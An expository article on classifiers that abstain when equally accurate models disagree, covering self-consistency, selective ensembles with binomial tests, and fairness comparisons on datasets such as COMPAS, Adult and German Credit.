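# Withholding a classifier's prediction when equally good models disagree: methods, fairness and costs

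## What it means for a classifier to abstain on an unstable case

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as defendants who will or will not reoffend, or borrowers who will or will not repay. Developers train one by fitting a mathematical model to past cases with known outcomes. Separate training runs produce slightly different models, and models of similar overall accuracy can make opposite predictions about the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. One proposed remedy is abstention, in which the system returns no prediction for a case on which the models disagree, and the decision must be made another way.

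Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, illustrated the problem with two criminal defendants. They trained 100 models to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, using the same method and settings but a new sample of the training records each time. All 100 models predicted that "Individual 1" would reoffend, but they split evenly on "Individual 2". A court that picked one of the models at random would be equally likely to get either prediction for Individual 2.

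The two people are extremes, since the researchers searched the data for the most and the least consistent case they could find. Cooper and colleagues also give the number of models as 100 in their main text but as ten in their appendix on reproducing the figure. The number affects how much an even split proves. If 70% of all the models that the process could produce would label a person the same way, ten of those models would still split five to five about one time in ten, whereas 100 would almost never split evenly. In a larger run of 101 random forests (models that each combine many decision trees), though, the models still divided roughly in half on nearly a quarter of the test cases.

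### Why retraining changes some predictions

The models in the two-defendant example are logistic regressions. For a person with recorded features x, such as age and number of prior offences, a logistic regression computes a score

r(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

which lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability of the positive class, here reoffending. Training consists of choosing the weights w and the constant b so as to make a penalty for wrong answers on the training records as small as possible. A threshold then converts the score into a label: the classifier predicts "will reoffend" if r(x) is at least τ, and "will not" otherwise. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, τ is 0.5. In general τ equals the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs, so a developer who thinks a missed reoffender three times as bad as a false alarm would set it at 0.25. Cooper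 and colleagues used 0.5 throughout.

The training records are only one sample of the people who might have ended up in the file. Researchers imitate fresh samples with the bootstrap, drawing new training sets from the original one with replacement, so that each set repeats some records and omits, on average, about 37% of them. Each set yields slightly different weights and therefore slightly different scores. A person whose score moves from 0.92 to 0.89 keeps the same label, but a move from 0.51 to 0.49 flips it, although the model's estimate has hardly changed. Flexible models such as decision trees can vary much more between training sets, so even a score far from the threshold may cross it.

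Training has other sources of randomness. A neural network usually starts from random weights and works through the records in random order, and both depend on the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Cooper and colleagues deliberately excluded these sources by using fixed settings and a training method with no random steps, so their results concern changes in the data. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), retraining a simple neural network with a new seed changed 6.0% of test decisions on a task of predicting income from US census data, 3.4% on a similar employment task, 3.6% on mortgage applications and 8.0% on hospital records of people with diabetes. The procedure also recalculated the decision threshold after retraining, which may account for part of the change. These figures are for one new seed, and trying more seeds would presumably change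 the decisions for some further people. The new seed also changed six of 60 statistical verdicts on the network, four about whether a difference was significant and two about whether results were equivalent.

Some people regard a prediction that depends on a random seed as unfair to the person it concerns. A court relying on either model could not point to anything about the defendant, Individual 2, that explains why one model predicts a new offence and an equally good one does not. Cooper and colleagues add that such arbitrariness can become discrimination if it affects one demographic group more than others. People disagree about whether arbitrariness by itself wrongs anyone.

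### Noise, bias and variance

Statisticians divide a classifier's error into noise, bias and variance, and abstaining when models disagree addresses variance most directly.

Noise is the error that no rule could avoid given the recorded features. If two defendants have identical records and only one reoffends, any fixed rule must be wrong about one of them. Bias, in the statistical sense, is error that comes from the kind of model the developer chose. A logistic regression draws a straight boundary between the classes, so if the true boundary curves, every logistic regression will tend to make mistakes in the same places. (In writing on fairness, "bias" often means discrimination instead, and "label bias" means that the recorded outcomes themselves reflect discrimination.) Variance is error that comes from training on one particular sample. Noise and bias are defined against the best possible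 classifier, which nobody normally has, but anyone with the training data and enough computing time can detect variance by training more models and counting how often they disagree about a case. Cooper and colleagues use this disagreement to measure self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process agree on the case.

Agreement therefore offers only limited reassurance. All 100 models agreed about Individual 1, but they could all be wrong, either because they share a bias or because the defendant's record is misleading.

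### Four recurring datasets

Most experiments on abstention and instability use a few public datasets. The sizes below are those of the versions that Cooper and colleagues used.

- **COMPAS**: records of 6,167 US defendants, which the news organisation ProPublica made widely known in 2016 in its analysis of a commercial risk-scoring tool of that name. The task is to predict reoffending within two years, and researchers usually compare defendants by race.
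- **Adult**: 30,162 people from an old US census extract. The task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and the usual comparison is between women and men.
- **German Credit**: 1,000 borrowers with good or bad credit. One category lumps single men together with women who are not single, and removing it to compare the sexes leaves 690 people, of whom at most about 200 go into the test set.
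- **HMDA**: home loan applications that US lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, more than 140 million of them for 2007 to 2017. The task is to predict whether the lender grants the loan. Cooper and colleagues used the 2017 files for New York (244,107 applications) and Texas (576,978).

### Coverage, selective error and group error rates

An abstention rule splits the test data into cases that receive a prediction and cases that don't. Coverage is the share that receive one, and the abstention rate is the share that don't. Selective error is the error rate on the predicted cases only, while full-coverage error is the error rate when the system has to predict on every case. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines g(x) as 1 if the system predicts on case x and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is then the average of g, and selective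 error is the average of (error × g) divided by coverage.

Abstaining can lower a classifier's selective error, which is its error rate on the cases it predicts, without improving any prediction. Suppose a system abstains on 200 of 1,000 people and makes 80 mistakes on the other 800, a selective error of 10%. If it would have made another 80 mistakes on the 200, its full-coverage error is 16%. Abstention has cut the reported error by more than a third, although the 800 people have the same labels they would have had without it.

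On the Adult dataset, individual random forests were wrong on about 17% of cases. Cooper and colleagues combined 101 of them into an ensemble that predicted by majority vote and abstained when too many members disagreed. The ensemble was wrong on about 8% of the cases it answered, and its majority vote would have been wrong on nearly 40% of the cases it abstained on. Their results imply that it abstained on roughly 23% of people, so its error would have been between 15% and 16% if it had answered every case. Voting therefore accounts for one or two percentage points of the improvement, and the rest comes from leaving out people whom the ensemble would often have got wrong. Leaving them out is much more useful if someone else can judge them better.

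An auditor also needs to know which mistakes a classifier makes. The false positive rate is the share of people with a truly negative outcome whom the classifier labels positive. For example, it could be the proportion of defendants who were marked as future reoffenders, among those who did not reoffend. The false negative rate is the share of people with a truly positive outcome whom the classifier labels negative. Fairness audits commonly compare these rates between groups and report the difference as a gap. When a classifier can abstain, an audit can also report the group abstention gap, the difference between two groups' abstention rates.

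Cooper and colleagues define the false positive rate in the usual way, as a share of people with a negative outcome. But in their tables the false positive and false negative figures add up to the total error, so they must be shares of everyone in the group. For random forests on COMPAS, the tables list false positives of 18.0% for non-white defendants and 16.0% for white defendants. They also imply that about 51% of the non-white defendants and 61% of the white defendants did not reoffend. Dividing by those shares gives conventional false positive rates of about 35% and 26%, which widens the gap from two points to nine. The false negative gap grows from 0.9 points to about 12, in the opposite direction. These figures are averages over individual models, before any abstention. Cooper and colleagues conclude that most benchmark tasks come close to equal error rates once one accounts for instability,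 but for COMPAS at least, that conclusion depends heavily on the unusual denominator.

### The older idea of a reject option

El-Yaniv and Wiener count two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, among the earliest studies of classifiers that can abstain. The later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, describes an optimum rule for rejecting cases and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Engineers came to call the ability to abstain a "reject option", and El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced the name "selective classification" for the same thing.

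Chow's rule uses the probability of each label to decide whether to reject a case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that, with two classes, the rule rejects a case if its probability of being positive falls in a middle band, for instance between 0.2 and 0.8. The width of the band depends on the penalty set for rejecting a case. In practice the true probability is unknown, so developers use one model's score instead. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, gives two general reasons to reject a case. The case may be novel, meaning too unlike anything in the training set, or it may be ambiguous, either because outcomes overlap in that region of the data (noise) or because the chosen kind of model cannot represent the true pattern (bias). Hendrickx and colleagues note that more training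 data will not necessarily resolve ambiguity.

Rules that respond to instability abstain when several models disagree, which is not the same as one model being uncertain. If five models all give a defendant a score of 0.55, each is close to undecided, and Chow's rule with a band from 0.2 to 0.8 would abstain. Yet all five predict reoffending, so a rule based on disagreement would keep the prediction. If three models instead give a score of 0.95 and two give 0.05, Chow's rule applied to any one of them would accept its prediction. Only a comparison of the models shows that the prediction depends on which one the developer happened to train.

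El-Yaniv and Wiener studied an early form of the disagreement rule. Their strategy is to compare all the models in a chosen class that fit the training data perfectly, and to abstain on any case where those models disagree. If the true rule belongs to the class, it must be one of these models, so a unanimous answer is certain to be right. However, the strategy can leave many cases without a prediction. For a finite class of models, the upper bound on the abstention rate shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training records, but for linear classifiers, some data distributions would force the strategy to abstain on every case.

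The proof assumes data without noise, but records of crime and credit are noisy. Defendants with identical files go on to behave differently, so no plausible model fits all of them. When all the models agree on a case in such data, retraining would seldom change the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong.

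## Measuring how unstable each prediction is

To find out which predictions depend on the training run, an auditor sets aside a test set and trains many models on other data, changing something between runs. Each of the B models then labels every test case. B0 is the number of models that label a case negative, and B1 is the number that label it positive.

The test cases have to stay out of training because flexible models partly memorise the records they learn from. On COMPAS, Cooper and colleagues report that random forests were around 95% accurate on their training records but wrong on more than a third of test cases. Forests that have memorised a defendant's outcome will tend to agree about that defendant, but this doesn't show how they would classify a new one. Repeated training is quick for datasets of this size, and the researchers trained several million models in roughly ten hours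 of computing time.

### What to vary between runs

The bootstrap draws new training sets to test whether a prediction depends on which people happened to be in the original data. It doesn't test the effect of other things that could have varied, such as how an agency collected the records or which settings the developer chose.

Changing only the random seed tests whether a prediction depends on randomness in the training itself. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues changed only the random starting weights of the last layer in 1,500 medical-imaging models and found that between 1.2% and 50% of cases were unstable, depending on the task and the type of network. But a logistic regression fitted by a method with no random steps comes out the same every time. Individual 2, the defendant on whom the bootstrapped models split evenly,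 would therefore appear perfectly stable in a seed test.

An auditor can also remove a single training record and retrain, to see whether the prediction for someone else changes. A prediction that flips this easily is hard to defend, but one that doesn't flip may still be unstable, because deleting one record changes the model very little. In a logistic regression on n records, deleting one typically shifts the weights in proportion to 1/n, whereas retraining on a bootstrap sample shifts them in proportion to 1/√n. With 4,900 records, about the size of a COMPAS training set, the bootstrap shifts the weights roughly 70 times as much. Trying every deletion would also take 4,900 retrainings.

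Instability also depends heavily on the kind of model. Using the same COMPAS records and bootstrap procedure, Cooper and colleagues found a self-consistency below 0.75 for about 23% of test cases with logistic regression, 54% with random forests and 63% with single decision trees. Logistic regression was also the most accurate, with an average error of 33%, compared with 36% to 39% for the others. Much of the instability an auditor would measure with decision trees therefore comes from the developer's choice of trees and would disappear with a simpler model.

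Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, treat such design choices as a source of arbitrariness in their own right and distinguish multiplicity from variance and uncertainty. Broden, Simson and Kern (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, built 900 versions of a system that predicts long-term unemployment from German administrative records by varying many design choices at once. For each version, they measured how many possible outcomes the model had to list for a person so that the list would contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, instead of counting votes. Design choices changed the length of these lists for groups defined by gender and nationality, and some versions with shorter lists fell short of the chosen rate for at least one group.

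Operators also retrain working systems on newer data, which can flip some predictions. *Exploring Predictive Arbitrariness as Unfairness via Predictive Multiplicity and Predictive Churn* compares these flips between two consecutive models, known as predictive churn, with disagreement among near-equally accurate models. It finds on real datasets that the two are distinct, so an auditor who has measured one cannot infer the other.

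### From votes to self-consistency

Self-consistency turns the votes on a case into one number. Among B models there are B(B − 1)/2 possible pairs, and B0 × B1 of those pairs contain one model from each side. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share of pairs that disagree, and self-consistency is the rest:

SC = 1 − 2·B0·B1 / (B(B − 1)).

Cooper and colleagues derive the same formula from variance. They define the variance of a case as the average penalty when one model's label is scored against another's. This equals (C01 + C10)·B0·B1 / (B(B − 1)), where C01 is the cost of a false positive and C10 the cost of a false negative. Doubling both costs would double this variance without changing any decision, so they set both to 1 and subtract the result from 1. The costs still affect stability through the decision threshold. If a person's scores all lie close to 0.3, their prediction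 is stable at a threshold of 0.5 but may be very unstable at a threshold of 0.3.

If a share p of the models that the process could produce label a case positive, the case's true self-consistency is p² + (1 − p)², which lies between 0.5 and 1. The formula's estimate of this value is correct on average, but a single estimate can fall slightly below 0.5 because the formula never pairs a model with itself.

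The table shows four votes among 101 models. The last column gives an approximate 95% confidence range for the true self-consistency, assuming the models are independent draws from the process.

| Votes | Disagreeing pairs, out of 5,050 | Self-consistency | 95% range for the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101–0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| 87–14 | 1,218 | 0.759 | 0.66 to 0.85 |
| 61–40 | 2,440 | 0.517 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
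| 51–50 | 2,550 | 0.495 | 0.50 to 0.52 |

A self-consistency of 0.7 requires a majority of about 82%, though it is easy to misread as 70% agreement. At the bottom of the scale, the scores for a 61–40 vote and a 51–50 vote differ by only 0.02.

The 87–14 vote is the narrowest that reaches 0.75, the level below which Cooper and colleagues have their ensemble abstain. Its range extends well to either side of that level, so another 101 models could easily put the same person below it. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many models. Very small numbers of models are much less reliable. If 85% of possible models would label a person positive, five models will agree unanimously 44% of the time. The ranges also cover only the chance variation in which models the auditor trained. If the original training file is unrepresentative, every bootstrap sample will be unrepresentative too, and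 training more models will not reveal the problem.

### Results on COMPAS and Adult

With 101 random forests, about half of the COMPAS test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 forests predicted a different outcome from the majority. Nearly one quarter of the cases divided the forests roughly in half and scored close to 0.5. Cooper and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten different divisions into training and test data, and the overall distribution barely changed, so these shares are much more certain than any one defendant's score. Predictions on Adult were more stable, with most cases above 0.9, but predictions for men were less stable than those for women.

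To compare groups, the researchers use the Wasserstein-1 distance. For each group, they plot the share of people whose self-consistency is at or below each level κ. If F0(κ) and F1(κ) are the shares for the two groups, the distance is the area between the curves:

W1 = ∫ |F0(κ) − F1(κ)| dκ, for κ from 0.5 to 1.

Two groups with the same distribution have a distance of zero. If one curve lies above the other throughout, the area between them equals the difference between the groups' average self-consistency.

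Cooper and colleagues report a distance of 0.127 between women and men on Adult and 0.007 between white and non-white defendants on COMPAS. By their stated formula, though, these figures are average gaps between the curves, not areas. The researchers averaged the gap over the 51 values that self-consistency can take with 101 models, so 0.127 means an average gap of 12.7 percentage points. If the gap were the same at every level, the area would be about 0.064. Because 23 of the 51 values lie below 0.6, the most unstable fifth of the scale gets nearly half the weight. Anyone comparing another system with these figures should average the same way.

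The distance does not show which group is worse off. Because it is never negative, two equally stable groups will usually have a small distance by chance. An auditor can shuffle the group labels at random and recompute the distance to see how large a chance result might be, which is especially useful for a dataset as small as German Credit. A developer who plans to abstain below a particular level also needs the gap between the groups at that level, which on Adult is about 17 points at 0.75.

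### Searching for models that conflict

Self-consistency gives most weight to the models that training produces most often, and it sets no minimum accuracy. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) instead compares the most accurate model of a given kind with every model of that kind whose training error is at most ε higher. Its first measure, ambiguity, is the share of people who would get a different label from at least one of these models. Its second, discrepancy, is the largest share whose labels would change if the developer switched to one of them.

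In an artificial example, Marx and colleagues divide 100 people into four groups of 25 and show four linear classifiers, each of which mislabels everyone in a different group. All four are 75% accurate, and any two disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100%, because everyone would get a different label from some other classifier. Yet three of the four classifiers label each person correctly, so the majority is always right.

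"Predictive Multiplicity in Classification" found a linear model for COMPAS that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but changed the labels of more than 17% of people. The paper also measured ambiguity, the share of people whose label changes under at least one model within that margin, and found it was 44%. To compute it, the paper fits the most accurate linear classifier that gives a particular person the opposite label, checks whether its error stays within the margin, and repeats this for each person. This search can find conflicting models that random retraining would miss, but it can also count a person as ambiguous because of one model that ordinary training would almost never produce.

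Accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. With two classes, one of them must be wrong wherever they differ, so discrepancy cannot exceed twice the best model's error plus ε. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and ε is 1%, the limit is 61%, which still allows a lot of disagreement.

Labels can also hide differences in risk. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, give an example of two models that perform almost equally well and assign everyone the same label, but estimate one case's risk at 9.3% and 40% respectively. They therefore report the lowest and highest risk assigned to each person by models of nearly equal accuracy, and they count a conflict when a model's risk estimate differs from the best model's by more than a chosen amount. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) describes the opposite problem, in which counting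 labels overstates disagreement because nearly equal scores fall on either side of a threshold. A lender who sets interest rates by risk needs to know the spread of scores, but when the decision is yes or no, a changed label affects the applicant even if the score barely changes.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that ambiguity would equal the abstention rate of a system that abstained on every conflicting case. Such a system would leave 44% of people without a prediction in the COMPAS result of Marx and colleagues.

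Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured self-consistency across 78 simple scoring rules of nearly equal accuracy. They built the rules as possible replacements for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to assess the risk of reoffending. On 1,881 releases from 2019, all 78 rules agreed about nearly 70% of people, and average self-consistency was 0.91, although the rules weighted the recorded features quite differently. That average is far above the lowest value the rules' accuracy allows. For example, if 78 models are each wrong on 30% of cases, average self-consistency could be as low as about 0.57.

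Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements contributed to the agreement, since every rule had to lower a person's risk score when that person made progress in rehabilitation and keep differences in error between groups comparably small. All the rules also came from the same training records, so the 0.91 does not measure how much the results would change with a new sample of inmates.

### Confidence scores as a substitute

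Training 101 models is unnecessary if one model's score already identifies the unstable cases. The Catalan results offer some support for this, because the disagreements were concentrated among people close to the decision threshold. However, Singh and Castillo averaged each person's distance from the threshold over all 78 rules, which an auditor with a single model cannot do.

Confidence scores are commonly checked for calibration. A model is calibrated if, for instance, about 70% of the people it scores at 0.7 turn out to have the outcome. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that calibrated models may still make conflicting predictions, and that researchers are still working out how multiplicity relates to estimates of uncertainty.

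A made-up population shows how such a conflict can arise. Half the people are young and half are old, and within each half, half have prior offences. Reoffending rates are 90% for young people with priors, 10% for old people without them, and 50% for everyone else. A model that uses only age gives young people a score of 0.7 and old people 0.3. A model that uses only priors gives 0.7 to people with priors and 0.3 to people without. Both models are calibrated and 70% accurate, but they make opposite predictions for half the population. The age model's predictions all have the same confidence, so its scores don't identify the people in that half.

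One model's score is therefore only a cheap first warning, useful when it lies close to the threshold.

### Models too large to retrain often

Lockfisch and colleagues consider bootstrap approaches largely infeasible for modern machine learning. An alternative that takes less computation is to disturb a trained network, for example by randomly switching off some of its units, and see whether its answer changes. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, combine a few retrained models with disturbances of this general kind. For each case, they measure how far the models' average score lies from the decision threshold and how much each model's score moves when they make small random changes to the case's numerical representation. A case counts as consistent if the average is far from the threshold and the individual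 scores hardly move.

Banerjee and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how smoothly the models behave, that a case with a high consistency score under the average of all the good models will very probably also get a high score from a small ensemble. The chance of failure falls exponentially as the numbers of models and random changes grow. A small ensemble will therefore rarely flag a stable case as unstable, but the proof does not guarantee that it will catch every unstable one.

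The experiments used language models adapted to classify text or rows of tabular data. The new measure matched established measures of multiplicity more closely than earlier consistency measures did. Using an ensemble instead of a single model substantially reduced the number of wrong predictions that escaped human review, but moderately increased the number of cases sent to reviewers.

A developer who uses a language model as a classifier can also give it the same case repeatedly and count the answers. The self-consistency formula can be applied to these votes, but they all come from one trained model and differ only because its output is sampled at random. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, two sampled answers will agree 82% of the time, regardless of what a retrained model would answer. If the model always chooses its most probable answer, agreement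 will be close to perfect even for a case that retraining would flip. Repeated sampling therefore measures one model's confidence indirectly. Comparing several separately adapted versions of the model, even only five or ten, comes closer to testing the effect of retraining.

### What disagreement cannot reveal

Even among the COMPAS defendants with a self-consistency of at least 0.75, the majority vote of the random forests was wrong for nearly one in four. Self-consistency is calculated by comparing the models' predictions with each other, not with the recorded outcomes. Cooper and colleagues suggest checking whether such consistent errors are concentrated in one demographic group, because that might point to discrimination in the recorded outcomes.

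Low agreement has more than one possible cause, and the votes do not show which one applies. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) describes 100 people with identical records, exactly 50 of whom have the outcome. Any fixed rule gives all 100 the same prediction, so it is wrong for 50 of them. If each bootstrapped model predicts whichever result is more common among these people in its training data, about half of the models will predict the outcome and half will not, so self-consistency will be about 0.5. Four people with identical records, two of whom have the outcome, would produce much the same split.

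The two groups call for different responses. If every underlying rate is equally plausible beforehand, the rate for the group of 100 has a 95% probability of being between about 40% and 60%. More records of the same kind would confirm that the outcome is close to a coin toss, and only new information about each person could improve the predictions. For the group of four, the range is about 15% to 85%, so more records might well reveal a clear majority. This difference can matter especially for minorities. In the Adult dataset, O'Neill and Costello found that 37% of non-white people belonged to groups of 25 or fewer with identical records, compared with 9% of white people.

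More data can also produce agreement without making the outcome much more predictable. If 60 of the 100 people had the outcome, about 97% of the bootstrapped models would predict it, and self-consistency would be about 0.94. If 550 of 1,000 people had it, almost all the models would predict it but would be wrong for 45% of the group.

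## Abstaining when a test cannot confirm the majority vote

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, use a statistical test to decide whether the models' vote on a case is lopsided enough for the system to return a prediction. Their "selective ensemble" returns the majority label only if the majority is too large to plausibly be due to chance in which models the developer trained.

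The aim is to find the mode prediction, the label that most models from a given training process would assign to the case. The developer can't train every possible model, so they have to infer it from a sample of them, much as a pollster infers the leading candidate from a survey.

### The procedure

The developer first trains n models, drawing a new random seed (or whatever else varies between runs) independently for each one. The system then handles each new case in four steps:

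1. Every model labels the case, and the system counts the votes.
2. The system takes the counts for the two most popular labels, nA for the winner and nB for the runner-up.
3. It calculates how often nA + nB tosses of a fair coin would divide at least as unevenly as these votes, in either direction. This probability is the p-value of a two-sided binomial test.
4. If the p-value is at most α, a limit that the developer chose beforehand, the system returns the winning label. Otherwise it abstains.

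Suppose ten models vote on a loan applicant and nine of them predict repayment. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses, 22 contain at least nine heads or at least nine tails, so the p-value is 22/1,024, or about 0.021. This is below the conventional α of 0.05, so the system predicts repayment. An 8–2 vote has a p-value of 0.109, so the system would abstain.

With five models and the same α, the system always abstains, because even a 5–0 vote has a p-value of 0.0625. The table shows the smallest majority that passes the test for ensembles of different sizes when there are two possible labels. The last column gives the chance that the ensemble returns any prediction for a person about whom 60% of all possible models would agree.

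| Models | Votes needed at α = 0.05 | Share of the vote | Chance of a prediction at 60% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | – | 0% |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 5% |
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 13% |
| 101 | 61 | 60% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 532 | 53% | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 5,099 | 51% | over 99% |

### Why testing the top two labels is enough

The system chooses which label to test after seeing the votes, and the leading label has probably had some luck. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, proved that the two-sided test already allows for this, however many labels there are. In their example, a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans gave Donald Trump 276 votes and Ted Cruz 214. They ignore the other respondents and calculate how often 490 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly. The p-value is 0.006, low enough to conclude that Trump led the whole field, assuming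 the poll was a random sample.

Ignoring all but the top two labels can change the result when there are more than two. If ten models classify a photograph by type of clothing and vote 8–1–1, the test compares 8 with 1 and confirms the winner with a p-value of 0.039, although an 8–2 vote would fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had already used the same test in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), where one model votes on many copies of an input, each with random noise added.

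With only two labels, the test is stricter than necessary. Hung and Fithian show that the chance of confirming a wrong winner among k labels is at most α(1 − 1/k), which is α/2 when k is 2. A developer who wants to limit this chance to 5% could therefore set α at 0.10, and five unanimous models would then be enough for a prediction. Larger ensembles would gain little, since ten models would still need 9 votes and twenty would still need 15. In *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, Sood (2024) similarly proves that, for two normally distributed measurements, a one-sided test is enough to show that the winner's true average is at least as large as the loser's.

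### What the guarantees cover

The main guarantee is that, for any case, a selective ensemble returns a label other than the mode prediction with probability at most α. This happens only if such a label wins the vote and the test then confirms it. Hung and Fithian showed that when such a label wins, the test confirms it with probability at most α, so the probability of both events is also at most α.

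An ensemble that always abstained would satisfy this guarantee. When an ensemble does return labels, more than 5% of them can differ from the mode prediction. Suppose 55% of possible models would approve an applicant. An ensemble of 20 models would abstain about 94% of the time, approve the applicant 5.5% of the time and reject them 0.6% of the time. The 0.6% is far below the 5% limit, but it makes up about a tenth of the predictions the ensemble returns for this applicant. Black and colleagues at one point describe α as the limit for cases where the ensemble doesn't abstain, but their theorem doesn't establish that.

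A second guarantee compares two separately trained selective ensembles. If the average abstention rate is at most β, they give different outputs for a randomly chosen case with probability at most 2(α + β). Cases where one ensemble abstains and the other predicts count as different outputs. Each ensemble returns the mode prediction unless it abstains (probability at most β on average) or returns another label (probability at most α). If both return the mode prediction, they agree, so adding these two probabilities for both ensembles gives the limit.

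The limit is loose in practice. Ensembles of 20 neural networks abstained on 2.4% of people in the Adult dataset, so with α at 0.05 the limit is 2 × (0.05 + 0.024), or 14.8%. Single networks were already below this limit, since 24 of them all agreed on more than 91% of people. For ensembles of ten networks on German Credit, the limit is 68%.

Two ensembles are much less likely to give opposite predictions than this limit suggests. With two labels, opposite predictions require one ensemble to confirm the mode prediction and the other to confirm the opposite label. If the ensembles are trained independently, this is most likely when the possible models are evenly split between the labels. Each ensemble then confirms a given label at most 2.5% of the time, so the chance that they confirm opposite labels is at most 2 × 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 800.

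These guarantees require the developer to fix the number of models in advance. If the developer kept adding models until the test passed, the vote count would eventually drift far enough from even by chance, and everyone would get a prediction, including people on whom the possible models are evenly split. Researchers have developed tests that avoid this problem for repeated answers from a single language model. *CITE* (2026) certifies that a chosen answer is the model's most frequent one, and its error limit holds no matter when the user stops sampling. *BARS* (2026) also samples in sequence and can refuse to answer, but its language-model experiments use a practical variant that its theorems do not cover. Both methods identify one model's most frequent answer, which may be wrong.

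The guarantees also cover only the kind of variation the developer sampled, so a majority confirmed across models trained with different random seeds might not hold if the models were trained on a new sample of records.

### Experiments on seven datasets

Black and colleagues tested selective ensembles on German Credit, Adult, a dataset of credit defaults in Taiwan, brain recordings for detecting seizures, patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin, photographs of clothing and images of colorectal cancer tissue. For each of the five non-image datasets, they trained 500 neural networks with different random seeds and another 500 on training sets that each lacked one record. For each image dataset, they trained 200 of each kind.

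They then drew 24 ensembles of the same size from each pool of 500 and compared all 276 possible pairs on every test case. They did the same with 24 single networks, and repeated all of this ten times with new draws. A case counted as inconsistent if any pair disagreed on it, so the shares of inconsistent cases in the table below are higher than the rate at which a typical pair disagrees. The table covers the five datasets without images, with varied seeds and α set to 0.05. Ordinary ensembles always return the majority label.

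| Dataset | Inconsistent cases, single networks | Inconsistent cases, ordinary ensembles of 20 | Abstention rate, selective ensembles of 10 | Abstention rate, selective ensembles of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0% | 15.5% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Adult | 8.7% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Warfarin | 9.8% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Seizure | 6.0% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

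Black and colleagues report no inconsistent cases on any of the seven datasets for selective ensembles of ten or more networks. Ordinary voting alone removed about three quarters of the inconsistent cases on German Credit and Adult. Selective ensembles removed the rest by abstaining. With 20 networks, they abstained on slightly more cases than the number that remained inconsistent under ordinary voting.

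On German Credit and Adult, removing one training record caused less disagreement than changing the seed. With one record removed, single networks were inconsistent on 26.2% of German Credit cases and 6.3% of Adult cases, and selective ensembles of 20 abstained on 7.9% and 1.8%. A stricter α increased abstention. At an α of 0.01, ten networks had to be unanimous to make a prediction, and with varied seeds they abstained on 44.9% of German Credit cases and 6.8% of Adult cases.

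The low abstention rates on Adult depend partly on the choice of model and on what varied between runs. Cooper and colleagues trained random forests on bootstrap samples of the same data and required a larger majority, and they describe their ensemble's abstention rate as quite high.

### What "no disagreement" leaves out

The reported zero disagreement covers only cases on which both ensembles returned a label. Cases where one ensemble abstained and the other predicted don't count as inconsistent. Ensembles of five networks are therefore also reported as having no disagreement, although they abstained on every case.

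With larger ensembles, some German Credit applicants received a prediction from one ensemble and none from another. The abstention rate of ten-network ensembles had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, or about three people in a test set of 200. If every ensemble had abstained on the same people, the rates would have been identical.

Such mismatches can be common for people on whom the models partly agree. If 80% of possible models would approve an applicant, an ensemble of ten will return a prediction about 38% of the time. If two such ensembles are trained separately, one will predict and the other abstain nearly half the time. Retraining a selective ensemble is very unlikely to turn an approval into a rejection, but it can easily change whether the applicant gets an automatic answer.

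Even the absence of opposite labels does not guarantee that none will occur later. If the possible models are evenly split on a person, there is about a 15% chance that at least two of 24 independent ensembles of 20 models will confirm opposite labels. A few such conflicts would have been unsurprising on German Credit, where ordinary ensembles of 20 were inconsistent on 15.5% of cases.

### Accuracy and explanations

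Black and colleagues count every abstention as an error when they report accuracy. By this measure, selective ensembles of 20 models were 66.4% accurate on German Credit, compared with 74.7% for ordinary ensembles. But the selective ensembles made predictions in only 83.5% of cases. Dividing 66.4% by 83.5% gives an accuracy of about 80% on those cases, or an error of about 20%, compared with about 25% for ordinary ensembles, which never abstain. On Adult, abstention reduced the error only from 15.8% to 15.0%, because the ensembles abstained on so few people.

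The same figures show that the majority vote would have been right on about half of the abstained cases in both German Credit and Adult, no better than random guessing between two labels. The system therefore gave up few useful predictions by abstaining, at least with ensembles of this size.

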